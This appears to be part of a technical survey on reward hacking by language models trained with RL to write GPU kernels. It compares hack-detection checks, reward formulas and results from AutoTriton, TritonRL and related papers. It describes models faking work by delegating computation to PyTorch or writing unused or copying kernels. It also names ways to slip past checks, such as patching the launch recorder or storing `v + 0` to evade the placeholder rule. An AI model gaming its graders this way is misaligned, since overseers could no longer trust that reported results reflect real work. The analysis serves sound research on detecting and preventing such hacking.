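KernelGYM also has a profiler, which measures how long each kernel takes and so gives more detail than a list of names. In one program, the model's kernel only summed over channels and took well under 1% of the GPU time. In another, the generated kernels took 86%, although a convolution still ran in PyTorch. For F, the profiler would show that `bias_relu` takes little of the layer's running time. The share of GPU time would not expose every copy, because `copy_kernel` in E also takes some time. A model could also raise the share by making its kernel slower.

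### Taking the kernel away

A program can launch a kernel and ignore the result, as in the unused-output case that Makora's team found. A check that looks only for a launch record would pass such a program.

*DRTriton*, published in March 2026, presents a test that rejects it. The verifier replaces each kernel with one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the program still passes, it didn't need its kernel. A grader could do the same with the recorder above by removing the call to `original_run`, so that a launch only adds a name to the list.

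| Submission | What `forward` returns without the kernel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: one kernel does everything | whatever was in the memory for `y` | pass |
| C: kernel never used | the correct output | reject |
| D: launch in a branch that never runs | the correct output | reject |
| E: kernel copies PyTorch's result | whatever was in the memory for `y` | pass |
| F: PyTorch does the matrix product | whatever was in the memory for `y` | pass |
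| Unused output | the correct output | reject |

E passes because its output is wrong without the kernel. PyTorch stores the correct result in `z`, but `forward` returns `y`, and only `copy_kernel` fills `y`. To catch E, a grader could replace the kernel with a plain copy instead of nothing. If the output stayed correct, the original kernel was only copying data. The grader would first have to identify which arguments are the kernel's input and output.

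Reused memory can also make the test give the wrong result for A. If the grader first runs A normally and then runs it on the same input without the kernel, `y` may be allocated in memory that still holds the correct answer. A would then appear not to need its kernel and would lose its reward. The grader can avoid this by using a new input for the second run or overwriting the old memory first.

DRTriton's verifier runs the replacement test after linting and compilation, and before comparing outputs on five random inputs. The same verifier selected the 2,026 examples for supervised fine-tuning, which keeps programs with idle kernels out of that training data. The paper covers the replacement test in one sentence of its description of the verifier and does not report how many programs the test rejects.

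The test suits a system that lets kernels replace only part of the PyTorch code. For complex programs, DRTriton's search procedure cuts the code into fragments of up to five operators and has the model write a kernel for each. It then replaces a fragment with its kernel, leaves the other operators to PyTorch, and keeps the fastest combination. A ban on PyTorch computation would reject such a program, which resembles F.

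### Watching for PyTorch operators

A grader can look for library code that does the kernel's work, instead of looking for the kernel itself. PyTorch's profiler lists the built-in operators that run, under internal names that begin with `aten::`. Every way of writing relu leads to the same operator in that list, and the product `x @ self.W` appears there too.

*MusaCoder* (June 2026) combines this list with static analysis. Its allowlist permits operators that create, copy or reshape arrays and excludes those that compute, such as matrix products, convolutions and sums. If `forward` triggers an excluded operator, the grader classes the submission as cheating, even if the output is correct. The model also receives the operator's name and a reminder to do the main computation in its own kernel. A separate check flags implausibly large speedups, which may come from tampering with the timer.

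The run-time check catches C, D and E, because PyTorch computes the layer in all of them. It also rejects F for its matrix product, so it enforces the same strict rule as ATRL's whitelist. However, a genuine program that calls PyTorch only for an unusual input, such as an empty batch, passes the run-time check if no test includes that input, but fails a whitelist that covers every branch.

The profiler is especially useful for CUDA submissions, because a host function that calls PyTorch from C++ triggers the same `aten::` operators as Python code. A direct call to cuBLAS wouldn't appear among those operators. To catch one, the grader would have to check the names of the kernels on the GPU or search the C++ source for library calls.

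*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) uses a narrower ban. It trains a model to write CUDA kernels as an agent, with a command line and up to 150 turns per training task. While a submission runs, a context manager (a Python construct that changes some behavior while a block of code runs) forbids calls to fallback functions in `torch.nn.functional`. This stops `F.relu(x)` and `nn.ReLU()`, which calls `F.relu` internally. If the ban covers only that module, it wouldn't stop any of submissions B to F, because they use `torch.relu` and `@`.

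The other safeguards that Dai and colleagues describe protect the measurements:

- File permissions keep the agent from changing the scripts that test and time its code.
- Every kernel must pass KernelBench's usual output test.
- The timing script waits for the GPU to finish, warms it up first and averages repeated runs.
- The agent has no web search, so it can't look up a solution.

They also removed training tasks whose output was constant or barely changed with the input, since a program could pass those without computing anything. File permissions matter more here than for a model that only submits an answer, because an agent with a command line could otherwise rewrite the test. ATRL's agent works under similar limits. Its reference files are read-only, and the verifier compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, to check that the reference and test inputs haven't changed.

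The trained agent produced correct programs for 98.8% of KernelBench's tasks. Dai and colleagues' main ablations test the agent loop, the reward and two preparatory training stages, but not these safeguards, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

### Where the checks differ

The table applies three run-time checks and ATRL's static placeholder rule to the same programs. It assumes that the replacement test uses fresh memory.

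| Program | Launch record | Replacement test | PyTorch operators at run time | Placeholder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: kernel never used | reject | reject | reject | pass |
| D: launch in a branch that never runs | reject | reject | reject | pass |
| E: kernel copies PyTorch's result | pass | pass | reject | reject |
| E, but the kernel stores `v + 0` | pass | pass | reject | pass |
| F: PyTorch does the matrix product | pass | pass | reject | pass |
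| Unused output | pass | reject | reject | pass |
| Genuine kernel that only reorders an array | pass | pass | pass | reject (wrong) |

The run-time ban on PyTorch operators catches every hack in the table, so it is the natural choice when the model must write the whole computation. If the task allows partial replacement, the ban would reject F, so the grader needs the other checks. The replacement test is then better than a launch record because it also rejects unused output. Both accept E, but adding the placeholder rule catches it. The version of E that stores `v + 0` passes all three checks.

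Static checks can also protect the run-time ones. The recorder above runs in the same Python process as the submission, so the submission could restore the original `run` method or replace it with one that adds false names to the list. A static rule against patching, like the one in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, would reject a direct assignment to `triton.runtime.JITFunction.run` before the program runs.

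## How does the verdict enter the reward?

When a check rejects a submission, most published systems give it the lowest reward on their scale. They differ in the reward they give an honest failure, a submission that tries to do the computation in its own kernel and gets it wrong. On hard tasks, where most honest attempts fail, this difference determines what the model learns.

### The published formulas

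AutoTriton has the simplest rule. The reward is 1 if the linter and the output test both accept the program and 0 otherwise, regardless of the program's speed.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained another model with 8 billion parameters and built the check into the reward as a factor, valid = syntax × func. The first term is 1 if the file contains a function marked `@triton.jit`. The second is 1 if a linter finds a call to the kernel and no reliance on PyTorch for the computation, and an LLM judge also accepts the program. The model has two rewards:

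- correctness reward = valid × correct
- speed reward = valid × min(speedup, 2), where a wrong output makes the speedup zero

Because valid multiplies both rewards, a hack earns nothing under either. A genuine kernel also loses both if the judge wrongly rejects it.

Tehrani and colleagues give a reward of 0 to a program without a reachable kernel, the same as for any other failure. Otherwise the reward is σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct kernel gets 0.55 at the baseline's speed and 0.77 at twice that speed, and even an extremely slow one gets about 0.31. Most of the reward therefore comes from correctness, and the team gives this as one reason training improved correctness much more than speed.

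The reward in *Dr. Kernel* is C × (1 + min(speedup, 3)), where C is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A program that launches no Triton kernel counts as incorrect, so it gets 0 without a separate term for hacking.

*MusaCoder* gives a program −1 if it doesn't compile, crashes, fails every test or uses a forbidden PyTorch operator. If the program passes only a share *q* of the tests, it gets −0.5 + 0.5*q*. A correct program without forbidden operators gets 1 plus a bonus for any speedup above 1.

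The paper's text says that a forbidden operator earns "zero reward", but its formula gives −1, which avoids a ranking problem. A reward of 0 would rank delegation above a kernel that fails to compile, and even above one that passes 90% of the tests, which gets −0.05.

Yang and colleagues give iCoder-27B some reward even when its kernel doesn't work, as long as the program passes the gates against hacking. A program that fails one of those gates gets 0. A correct kernel gets 1.0 if it is more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference and 0.5 if it isn't. One that compiles but returns a wrong output gets 0.2, and one that doesn't compile gets 0.05.

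ATRL also rewards partial progress by summing weighted terms. The table compares the seven systems, each of which measures speed against its own baseline. "Wrong" means that the program compiles but fails every test.

| System | Rejected as a hack | Doesn't compile | Wrong | Correct, equal speed | Correct, twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TritonRL, correctness / speed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
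| Makora | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| MusaCoder | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 plus a bonus |
| iCoder-27B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ATRL | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Only the order of the numbers within a row matters, because GRPO only compares answers to the same task within one system. A hack earns the same reward as an honest failure in the first five rows and a lower reward in the last two.

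### ATRL's formula for three submissions

The formula in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* has five terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Passes the static check | 0.02 |
| Compiles | 0.15 |
| Share of test cases passed | 0.60 × the share |
| Passes all test cases | 0.13 |
| Speed, only if all cases pass | 0.40 × min(speedup / 2, 1) |

A submission that fails the static check gets 0 because the verifier stops there and adds none of the later terms. A correct kernel that is as fast as PyTorch gets 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.90 from the first four terms and 0.40 × ½ = 0.20 for speed, or 1.10 in total. At twice PyTorch's speed, it gets the full 0.40, for the maximum total of 1.30.

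For the second case, the paper says that a correct implementation "with no speedup receives 0.90", but the formula gives 1.10 at a speedup of 1 and approaches 0.90 only as a kernel becomes extremely slow. Either "no speedup" means a speed term of zero, or the actual code rewards only speed above PyTorch's. If the code does that, all correct kernels slower than PyTorch would earn the same reward, and training would not encourage the model to make a slow kernel a little faster.

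Under the printed formula, an honest kernel at half of PyTorch's speed gets 1.00. Submission B, the plain PyTorch version, would get 1.10 if it passed the static check. Without the check, a model could therefore earn more by delegating to PyTorch than by writing a working but slower kernel.

### What GRPO does with these numbers

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Li and colleagues use the standard formula:

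advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model gives four answers to the same task. Two are genuine kernels, one correct and one wrong, and the other two delegate to PyTorch and so return the right output. If the reward depends only on the output test, the wrong kernel gets 0 and the other three answers get 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each answer that passes has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong kernel has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. Training therefore reinforces each delegating answer as much as the correct kernel and strongly discourages the other genuine attempt.

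If a gate gives hacks a reward of zero, the four rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same. The genuine kernel's advantage is now +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. The gate triples the push towards the genuine success and reverses the push towards delegation, but it penalizes the genuine attempt that failed as much as the two hacks.

If both honest answers fail, the rewards without the gate are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each delegating answer has an advantage of +1. With the gate, all four rewards are 0. No answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. This is better than learning to delegate, but the system has used four evaluations and the model is just as likely to delegate next time.

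Such groups are common on hard tasks. If an honest attempt succeeds 5% of the time, a group of four honest attempts has an 81% chance of containing no success, and a group of sixteen has a 44% chance. If half of the sixteen answers delegate, only eight honest attempts remain, and the chance that none of them succeeds rises to 66%. Frequent delegation therefore reduces the model's chances of discovering a working kernel.

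There are several ways to get more signal on such tasks:

- **Start with a capable model.** Tehrani and colleagues chose GPT-5 partly for this reason. When they trained smaller open models, the reward soon stopped rising.
- **Choose easier tasks first.** Yang and colleagues measured how often the model solved each task. They began mostly with tasks that it solved more than half the time, and moved to harder ones as it improved.
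- **Try again with feedback.** *MusaCoder* turns a group in which every answer failed into a repair task, so that the model sees what went wrong before its next attempt.
- **Give a rare success more weight.** *Dr. Kernel* compares each answer with the mean of the others, leaving the answer itself out, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success then has an advantage of 1 instead of 0.75. This doesn't help when all four rewards are zero.

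### Why a reduced reward is not enough

For iCoder-27B, Yang and colleagues decided against giving detected hacks a partial reward, say 0.3, that is lower than the reward for a genuine kernel. A designer may be reluctant to give zero to a program that returns the right output, particularly if the check sometimes makes mistakes. But the formula for the advantage shows how strongly a partial reward can still encourage hacks.

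The next table gives the advantages for the group of four under different rules. In the upper half, the honest answer that fails compiles. In the lower half, both honest answers fail, and only the first compiles.

| Reward rule | First honest answer | Second honest answer | Each delegating answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First honest answer is correct** | | | |
| Output test only | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
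| 0.3 for a detected hack | +1.63 | −1.09 | −0.27 |
| 0 for a detected hack | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| ATRL's formula | +1.71 | −0.32 | −0.69 |
| **Both honest answers fail** | | | |
| Output test only | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.3 for a detected hack | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 for a detected hack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ATRL's formula | +1.72 | −0.39 | −0.67 |

When both honest answers fail, cutting the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.3 has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the cut and delegation still has an advantage of +1. A reward of 0.01 would give almost the same advantage. In the upper half, the reduced reward does discourage delegation, but it discourages the honest failure four times as strongly.

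A larger penalty doesn't necessarily discourage hacks more. In a group with only two different rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether a hack gets 0 or −100. To discourage hacks on hard tasks, a hack has to get a lower reward than an honest failure.

### Small credit for honest failures

ATRL's formula and iCoder-27B's reward levels both create this ranking. In the lower half of the table, the kernel that compiles gets 0.17, the one that doesn't gets 0.02, and the hacks get 0. The model therefore learns from a group without a correct kernel, and it learns to delegate less.

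However, the kernel that compiles but returns wrong results has an advantage of +1.72, almost the same as the +1.71 for a correct kernel in the upper half. GRPO scales reward differences by their spread within the group, so a small reward has a large effect when the other answers earn even less. If one of four answers passes the static check but doesn't compile, and the check rejects the other three, its reward of 0.02 gives it an advantage of +1.73. Training could therefore lead the model to keep writing code that passes the syntax-tree check but doesn't run.

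This is probably a smaller risk than reinforcing delegation. Once another answer to the same task passes some tests, it earns much more than 0.02, and the merely valid program's reward falls below the mean. A program that delegates returns the right output, so unless the check catches it, only a faster program can rank above it.

The credit for a valid tree also depends on a reliable check. Under ATRL's rules, wrongly rejecting a genuine kernel lowers its reward by 0.17 if it compiles but returns wrong results, and by at least 0.90 if it is correct. A wrong rejection does more harm under iCoder-27B's rules because they rank hacks last. A correct kernel rejected by mistake then ranks below a file that doesn't compile, so the model learns to avoid a working solution.

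### Partial delegation and the profiler

A gate can only accept or reject F, which leaves the matrix product to PyTorch. *Dr. Kernel* grades such programs with an extra term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

reward = C × (1 + speedup + share)

Suppose F has a speedup of 1.1 and its kernel takes 10% of the GPU time, while A does everything in one kernel but has a speedup of only 0.7. The extra term raises F's reward from 2.1 to 2.2 and A's from 1.7 to 2.7. The paper argues that the speedup dominates because the share can't exceed 1, so a model can't raise its reward with inefficient code that covers more of the work. That holds for large speedups, but near a speedup of 1 the two terms are about equally large. In this example the slower program gets the higher reward, which is desirable only if the goal is to train a model to write complete kernels.

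In E, a useless kernel copies PyTorch's result. Suppose the PyTorch part takes as long as the whole reference and the copy takes *k* times that long. If GPU time accounts for the whole running time, the speedup is 1/(1 + *k*) and the share is *k*/(1 + *k*). These add up to 1, so the formula gives E a reward of 2 however slow the copy is.

A second filter in the same system could favor the slow copy. It removes from the training data every answer with a share of 30% or less, keeps every answer with 40% or more, and keeps some of those in between. A fast copy would usually fall below 30%, and the model would learn nothing from it. A copy that took two thirds as long as the PyTorch part would reach 40% and stay in the training data. The profiler therefore works best after a placeholder check has removed programs like E.

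For ordinary partial delegation, such as the kernel that only summed over channels, the filter is milder than a penalty because it drops the program, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. With the extra term and the filter, more of the trained model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. A separate correction for unstable training had not achieved this on its own.

### When there is no verdict

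Sometimes the system can't judge a submission because a GPU fails or a service drops the request. A reward of zero would count the fault as the model's mistake. Yang and colleagues retry such cases and record −1 if there is still no verdict. This value marks the answer as missing, rather than penalizing it as −1 does in MusaCoder, and the trainer leaves the answer out of the mean, the standard deviation and the update.

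Replacing a missing reward with the group's mean distorts the advantages of the other answers. Suppose a group of four answers has rewards of 1 and 0 and two missing verdicts. Yang and colleagues calculate the standard deviation with N − 1 in the denominator, so the two judged answers alone give advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. If the missing rewards were filled in as 0.5, the standard deviation would shrink and the advantages would grow to +1.22 and −1.22, with no new information about either answer.

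The same distinction makes sense for a static check. If the checker runs an older version of Python than the submission needs, `ast.parse` can report a syntax error in a valid file. That is a fault in the checker, and a reward of zero would teach the model to avoid correct code.

### Telling the agent why

An agent that works over several turns can also read the verdict and revise its program. In ATRL, the agent learns from its prompt that the AST check enforces the whitelist for `forward`, and it gets repair advice with each rejection. Tehrani and colleagues built a similar tool that returns the reason it flagged a hack and advice on avoiding the hack. When they published, their model used the tool only after training.

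These messages can help a model that has broken a rule by accident. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* compares an untrained model with and without ATRL's full set of aids. With the aids, the number of tasks solved rose from 49 to 71 of 100 on KernelBench's first level and from 7 to 34 of 100 on the second, but fell from 4 to 2 of 50 on the third. The aids include test reports, profiling and a library of advice on Ascend hardware as well as the static check's messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the messages contributed.

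The agent also learns from the messages what the checker looks for. When a session becomes too long, ATRL's agent replaces the history with a summary, with a section for the rules it has discovered, including bans from the AST check. The instructions require every later summary to keep these rules. The list helps an honest agent avoid repeating mistakes, but it would be just as useful for finding a gap in the check. If the agent learns from the report on E that the kernel only stores loaded values, it can move the computation into the kernel, or it can change `v` to `v + 0` to get around that rule.

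Keeping the rules secret would offer limited protection, because the agent can also learn them from the reward. If one answer in a group gets past the check and the others don't, GRPO reinforces it whether or not a message explained the difference. A message mainly lets the agent find a gap in the rules within one session instead of over many training steps. Detailed advice therefore seems reasonable for rules that are hard to satisfy without doing the work, such as a complete ban on PyTorch computation, with less detail for rules about the form of the code, such as ATRL's definition of a placeholder.

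The reward also has to account for hacks that the agent later repairs. If only the best turn counted, the agent could delegate first, read the report and then write a real kernel at no cost. *MusaCoder* prevents this with a weighted sum:

reward = α × first turn + (1 − α) × best turn + a bonus for early success

The paper recommends a fairly large α. With α = 0.8, a session that delegates in the first turn (−1) and produces a correct kernel at equal speed in the second (+1) gets −0.6 before any bonus, whereas a session that starts with the correct kernel gets +1.

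ATRL handles the opposite case, in which an agent writes a real kernel and later replaces it with a hack. It divides a long session at each summary and scores each segment as half the session's final reward plus half the change in reward during that segment. If the first segment ends with a correct kernel at equal speed (a reward of 1.10), and in the second the agent moves the computation to PyTorch and finishes with a reward of 0, the first segment scores +0.55 and the second −0.55. A single reward for the whole session would give both segments 0, and training would discourage writing the kernel as much as removing it.

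## Does the check reduce reward hacking in practice?

Training with a check seems to reduce the hack that the check looks for. Whether it reduces delegation overall is much less clear, because a model can switch to a hack that the check misses, as happened in iCoder-27B's pilot.

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained AutoTriton with and without the check. On Level 1 of KernelBench, 25 of the model's 100 answers contained no kernel after training without the check, compared with 6 after training with it. This gap of 19 points is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in sampling the answers. However, it comes from a single pair of training runs, and a second pair might give a different gap.

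The count also misses kernels that are never called, so it would have fallen just as far if the model had only added such kernels and delegated as often as before. Finding out whether this happened requires scoring AutoTriton's answers with a stricter check than the one used to train it.

### AutoTriton under a stricter verifier

Woo and colleagues did this when they compared AutoTriton with their own model, TritonRL. Each model gave ten answers per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one answer passed. There were two ways of scoring:

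- **Lenient:** the file contains a decorated kernel and the program returns the right output.
- **Strict:** the program must also satisfy the linter and the LLM judge that TritonRL's reward uses to detect delegation.

The February 2026 revision of the paper gives these shares of solved tasks, for single operators (Level 1) and chains of operators (Level 2):

| Model | Level 1, lenient | Level 1, strict | Level 2, lenient | Level 2, strict |
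|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton's reward used a rule close to the lenient one. Under the strict rule, its score drops by 30 points on Level 1 and almost to zero on Level 2, whereas TritonRL's score drops by only 3 points on Level 1.

AutoTriton's original results already contained a hint of this. With ten answers per task, Li and colleagues reported 68% correct on Level 1 and 88% on Level 2, although the chains of operators in Level 2 should be harder to implement than the single operators in Level 1. A chain is easier if the model writes a kernel only for its simplest operator, as AutoTriton often did.

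AutoTriton's training examples may be partly to blame for this, along with its weak check. Li and colleagues produced some of them by running PyTorch code through `torch.compile` and having a language model tidy up the result. Code compiled this way can leave the compute-heavy operator to a library. Woo and colleagues show an example from KernelBook in which an external routine does the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias. A model that imitates such programs learns to call a library for the heavy operator before it has received any reward.

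KernelLLM shows that imitation can be enough. It is another model with 8 billion parameters, and it learned from KernelBook's examples without any reinforcement learning, so it had no reward to hack. The October 2025 version of Woo and colleagues' paper gives its results:

| KernelLLM | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, tasks with a valid answer | 100% | 42% |
| Level 1, tasks solved | 29% | 20% |
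| Level 2, tasks solved | 3% | 0% |

An answer is valid if it passes the checks on the code, even if its output is wrong. On Level 2, the strict verifier accepted none of KernelLLM's answers as valid.

For this reason, Woo and colleagues kept KernelBook's tasks but had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write new solutions, which gave them about 58,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. TritonRL may therefore have delegated less than AutoTriton at the start of reinforcement learning. In the October version, the strict rule lowered its Level 1 score only from 47% to 44% before reinforcement learning, and from 58% to 56% afterwards. The verifier may have kept delegation low on these tasks, but it can't have reduced it by much because there was so little to begin with.

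### Why Level 2 is hard to interpret

TritonRL's results on Level 2 are much less reassuring. The next table compares them with those of models that had no training of this kind. It includes two versions of TritonRL, one that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another that learned from solutions by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Lenient | Strict | Share of lenient successes lost |
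|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 94% | 1% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, TritonRL's base model | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek), before reinforcement learning | 67% | 13% | 81% |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek), after | 77% | 23% | 70% |
| TritonRL (GPT-OSS), after | 30% | 23% | 23% |

Reinforcement learning raised both scores of the DeepSeek version by 10 points, so the gap between them stayed at 54. The October version of the paper shows the same pattern, with a gap of 35 points before and after training. The model learned to solve more tasks genuinely, but the number of tasks on which its only successful answers broke the rules did not change.

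One reason may be that the default training used only single-operator tasks, so the verifier never penalized partial delegation in longer chains. But training only on chains didn't help either. In the October version, the share of Level 2 tasks with at least one valid answer fell from 67% before reinforcement learning to 57% after it. Training on an equal mix of single-operator tasks and chains raised the share to 74%. Woo and colleagues suggest that genuine successes on chains are too rare to learn from, which is consistent with how GRPO computes its updates.

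The choice of teacher made a much bigger difference. Before reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek version's results look like those of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the student learned to delegate from its teacher. The GPT-OSS version loses only 7 points under the strict rule, and far fewer of its apparent successes are delegation, but both versions end up genuinely solving 23% of tasks.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B also show that a large gap isn't proof of reward hacking. Neither model had gone through this training, yet both delegated. They may have been doing only what the prompt allowed. Woo and colleagues' prompt allows partial replacement, as KernelBench's does, but their judge's instructions forbid leaving any part of the core computation to PyTorch. Submission F therefore follows the prompt but counts as cheating under the judge's instructions.

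The scores don't distinguish programs like F from those like C and E. AutoTriton's fall from 94% to 1% could mean that it almost always hacks on Level 2, or that it almost always writes a kernel for only the easy operators and leaves the rest to PyTorch, which an engineer might accept. Level 1 is a fairer test because most of its tasks have no second operator to leave to PyTorch.

Some of the judge's other rules have little to do with cheating. A kernel must address a known performance bottleneck and should use the GPU's parallelism efficiently, so the judge could reject a legitimate kernel for being pointless or slow. In other cases the judge seems more lenient than its instructions. Woo and colleagues show a program for mean squared error as one of TritonRL's successes, although its kernel only adds up the squared errors and PyTorch does the final division. The exception is reasonable because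 the division involves only a single number, but it means that the strict scores depend on how the judge applies its rules.

### What ten attempts hide

These percentages are also a poor measure of how often a model hacks, because a task counts if just one of its ten answers is good. If a model delegated in nine answers out of ten and the answers were independent, about 65% of tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would still have at least one genuine attempt.

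Woo and colleagues' appendix shows how much this matters for the GPT-OSS version of TritonRL:

| Tasks with a valid answer | One answer per task | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 44% | 85% | 94% |

With one attempt per task, more than half of the model's Level 2 answers failed the verifier, even though the model had trained with it. Some of these answers may be malformed or unfinished rather than hacks. Still, a reader who saw only the last column would think the problem had almost disappeared.

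Woo and colleagues' breakdown of individual answers on Level 1 is more informative. They sorted ten answers to each of 100 tasks by whether they lacked a Triton kernel, contained one but failed the functional checks, or were correct. AutoTriton had a much higher share of answers with a kernel that failed the functional checks than its base model did, so its training may have taught it to write them. TritonRL had fewer answers without a kernel, and fewer that failed the functional checks, than its own base model.

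This comparison favors TritonRL in one respect, because the verifier that scored the answers was also part of TritonRL's reward, while AutoTriton never trained with it. A model can learn what a particular linter and judge accept, which would raise its score even if it didn't delegate less. An independent measure would be fairer, but it may give a very different number. *Dr. Kernel*, for example, reports 10% for AutoTriton on Level 1.

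Small differences in these tables mean little. The revised paper gives a Level 1 score of 83% in one table and 88% in another for what appears to be the same model. In the October version, three untrained Qwen3 models had valid answers on more Level 1 tasks under the strict rule than under the lenient one (73% against 54% for the smallest). That can't happen if both rules judge the same answers and the strict rule only adds conditions. AutoTriton's losses are too large for such errors to explain, but TritonRL's 3-point loss on Level 1 could as easily be zero or 8.

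### One base model, two recipes

The best available comparison between a weak check and a strong one starts from the same model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning. AutoTriton was built on it, and Woo and colleagues trained it separately with TritonRL's recipe. They scored the base model and both trained versions with the strict verifier, using ten answers per task.

| Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | Level 1, valid | Level 1, solved | Level 2, valid | Level 2, solved |
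|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 91% | 19% | 49% | 1% |
| AutoTriton's recipe | 97% | 57% | 11% | 1% |
| TritonRL's recipe | 99% | 61% | 86% | 17% |

On Level 2, AutoTriton's recipe made valid answers much rarer than they had been, and TritonRL's made them much more common. Neither the base model nor the evaluation can explain the difference. (The 11% itself is uncertain. The October version had 70% for AutoTriton, although only 3% of tasks had a valid answer that also compiled.)

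But the recipes differ in much more than the check. TritonRL uses different tasks, takes its examples from GPT-OSS and augments the inputs. It also rewards speed, which AutoTriton doesn't, and rewards the model's reasoning and code separately. The choice of teacher affected the Level 2 results so much that the examples alone might account for a large part of the difference.

Training with TritonRL's full recipe but without the verifier could separate these causes, but Woo and colleagues didn't run that ablation. Their ablations all keep the verifier and vary how much of the reward depends on correctness and how much on speed, how fast the model's reasoning changes relative to its code, which tasks it trains on, and whether the code is rewarded for correctness or for speed. In the October version, between 92% and 100% of Level 1 tasks had a valid answer in every variant, so these settings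 had little effect on validity there. That version also concludes from the ablations that robust reward design is essential, but they can't show this without a variant that removes the verifier.

Li and colleagues removed their check in an ablation, but they counted only missing decorators. If they had also counted uncalled kernels and operators left to PyTorch, both with and without the check, the experiment would show whether the check reduced delegation or only changed its form.

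### Solving more tasks is not the same as hacking less

Other teams report that their systems solve more tasks, and their systems include a static check. That doesn't tell us what the check contributed.

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* compares untrained models with and without ATRL's aids, which it calls a harness. Besides KernelBench, it uses NPUKernelBench, a set of 95 tasks for Ascend accelerators, and tests a second model there. These are the totals over all levels:

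| Benchmark and model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (250 tasks), Qwen3.6-35B | 60 | 107 |
| NPUKernelBench (95 tasks), Qwen3.6-35B | 25 | 51 |
| NPUKernelBench (95 tasks), Qwen3.8-27B | 50 | 57 |

The static check is only one of these aids. Qwen3.8-27B, which starts from a much better score, gains far less. This fits the paper's explanation, which does not involve hacking, that the harness supplies hardware knowledge the model lacks.

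The comparison also can't show what a check does during training, because neither model was trained between the two conditions. It is also an ambiguous test of the check's messages, because the result depends on whether the static check also scored the runs without the harness. If it did, the model may have lost points there by breaking rules it had never seen. If it didn't, programs that delegated to PyTorch could have counted as solved, in which case the measured gain understates how much the harness helped. Isolating the effect of the static check's messages would require removing only those messages and keeping the rest of the harness.

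Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning, which raised its share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0% on an extended KernelBench with 264 problems, and to 83.7% with three rounds of refinement. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Their headline results don't include a hack rate before or after training, or a comparison with a model trained without the checks.

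The team wanted a large gain in correctness, but undetected delegation would also produce one. The speed results don't show whether delegation occurred. The average speedup over PyTorch's compiler rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical kernel was still slower than compiled code, as ordinary PyTorch code often is.

There is reason to believe that much of the gain is real. Submissions had to pass both the reachability analysis and the LLM judge to earn a reward, and the extended benchmark leaves out problems that a program could solve with a constant or without computing anything. But a count of hacks would be better evidence. The team's grader decides whether each submission is a hack, so the team could easily report the share it rejected at the start and end of training. Comparing the two would show whether the model tried fewer of the hacks that the grader can detect. Finding the others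 would take a separate review of the accepted answers.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment trains the same model several times and changes only the check. Every run would use the same supervised examples, tasks, prompt and number of training steps. All runs would reward a correct output, and each condition would add one requirement to those of the condition above it:

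| Added requirement | What the comparison with the row above would show |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| The file contains a kernel | Whether the existence test reduces delegation or only adds unused kernels |
| `ModelNew` reaches the kernel | Whether the model moves on to launches that never run and to copying kernels |
| No PyTorch computation and no placeholder kernels | Whether a whitelist leads to genuine kernels or only to more failures |
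| An LLM judge accepts the program | What a judge adds once the static checks are in place |

The prompt would have to specify whether the model may leave some operators to PyTorch, and the scoring would have to apply the same rule. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the confusion over Level 2.

To compare the trained models, the researchers would need a measure that none of the rewards had used. They could record which kernels and library operators run, and have people who don't know which model wrote each answer sort a random sample into correct kernels, honest failures, partial replacements and full delegation. The researchers should calculate the share in each category from all sampled answers, not just the best of ten.

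An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hack rate from 10% to 5% requires about 430 answers per condition, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. For all five conditions, that is about 2,150 answers to read. The number needed would be somewhat higher because answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. Each condition would also need several training runs, since a hack that appears in one run may never appear in another.

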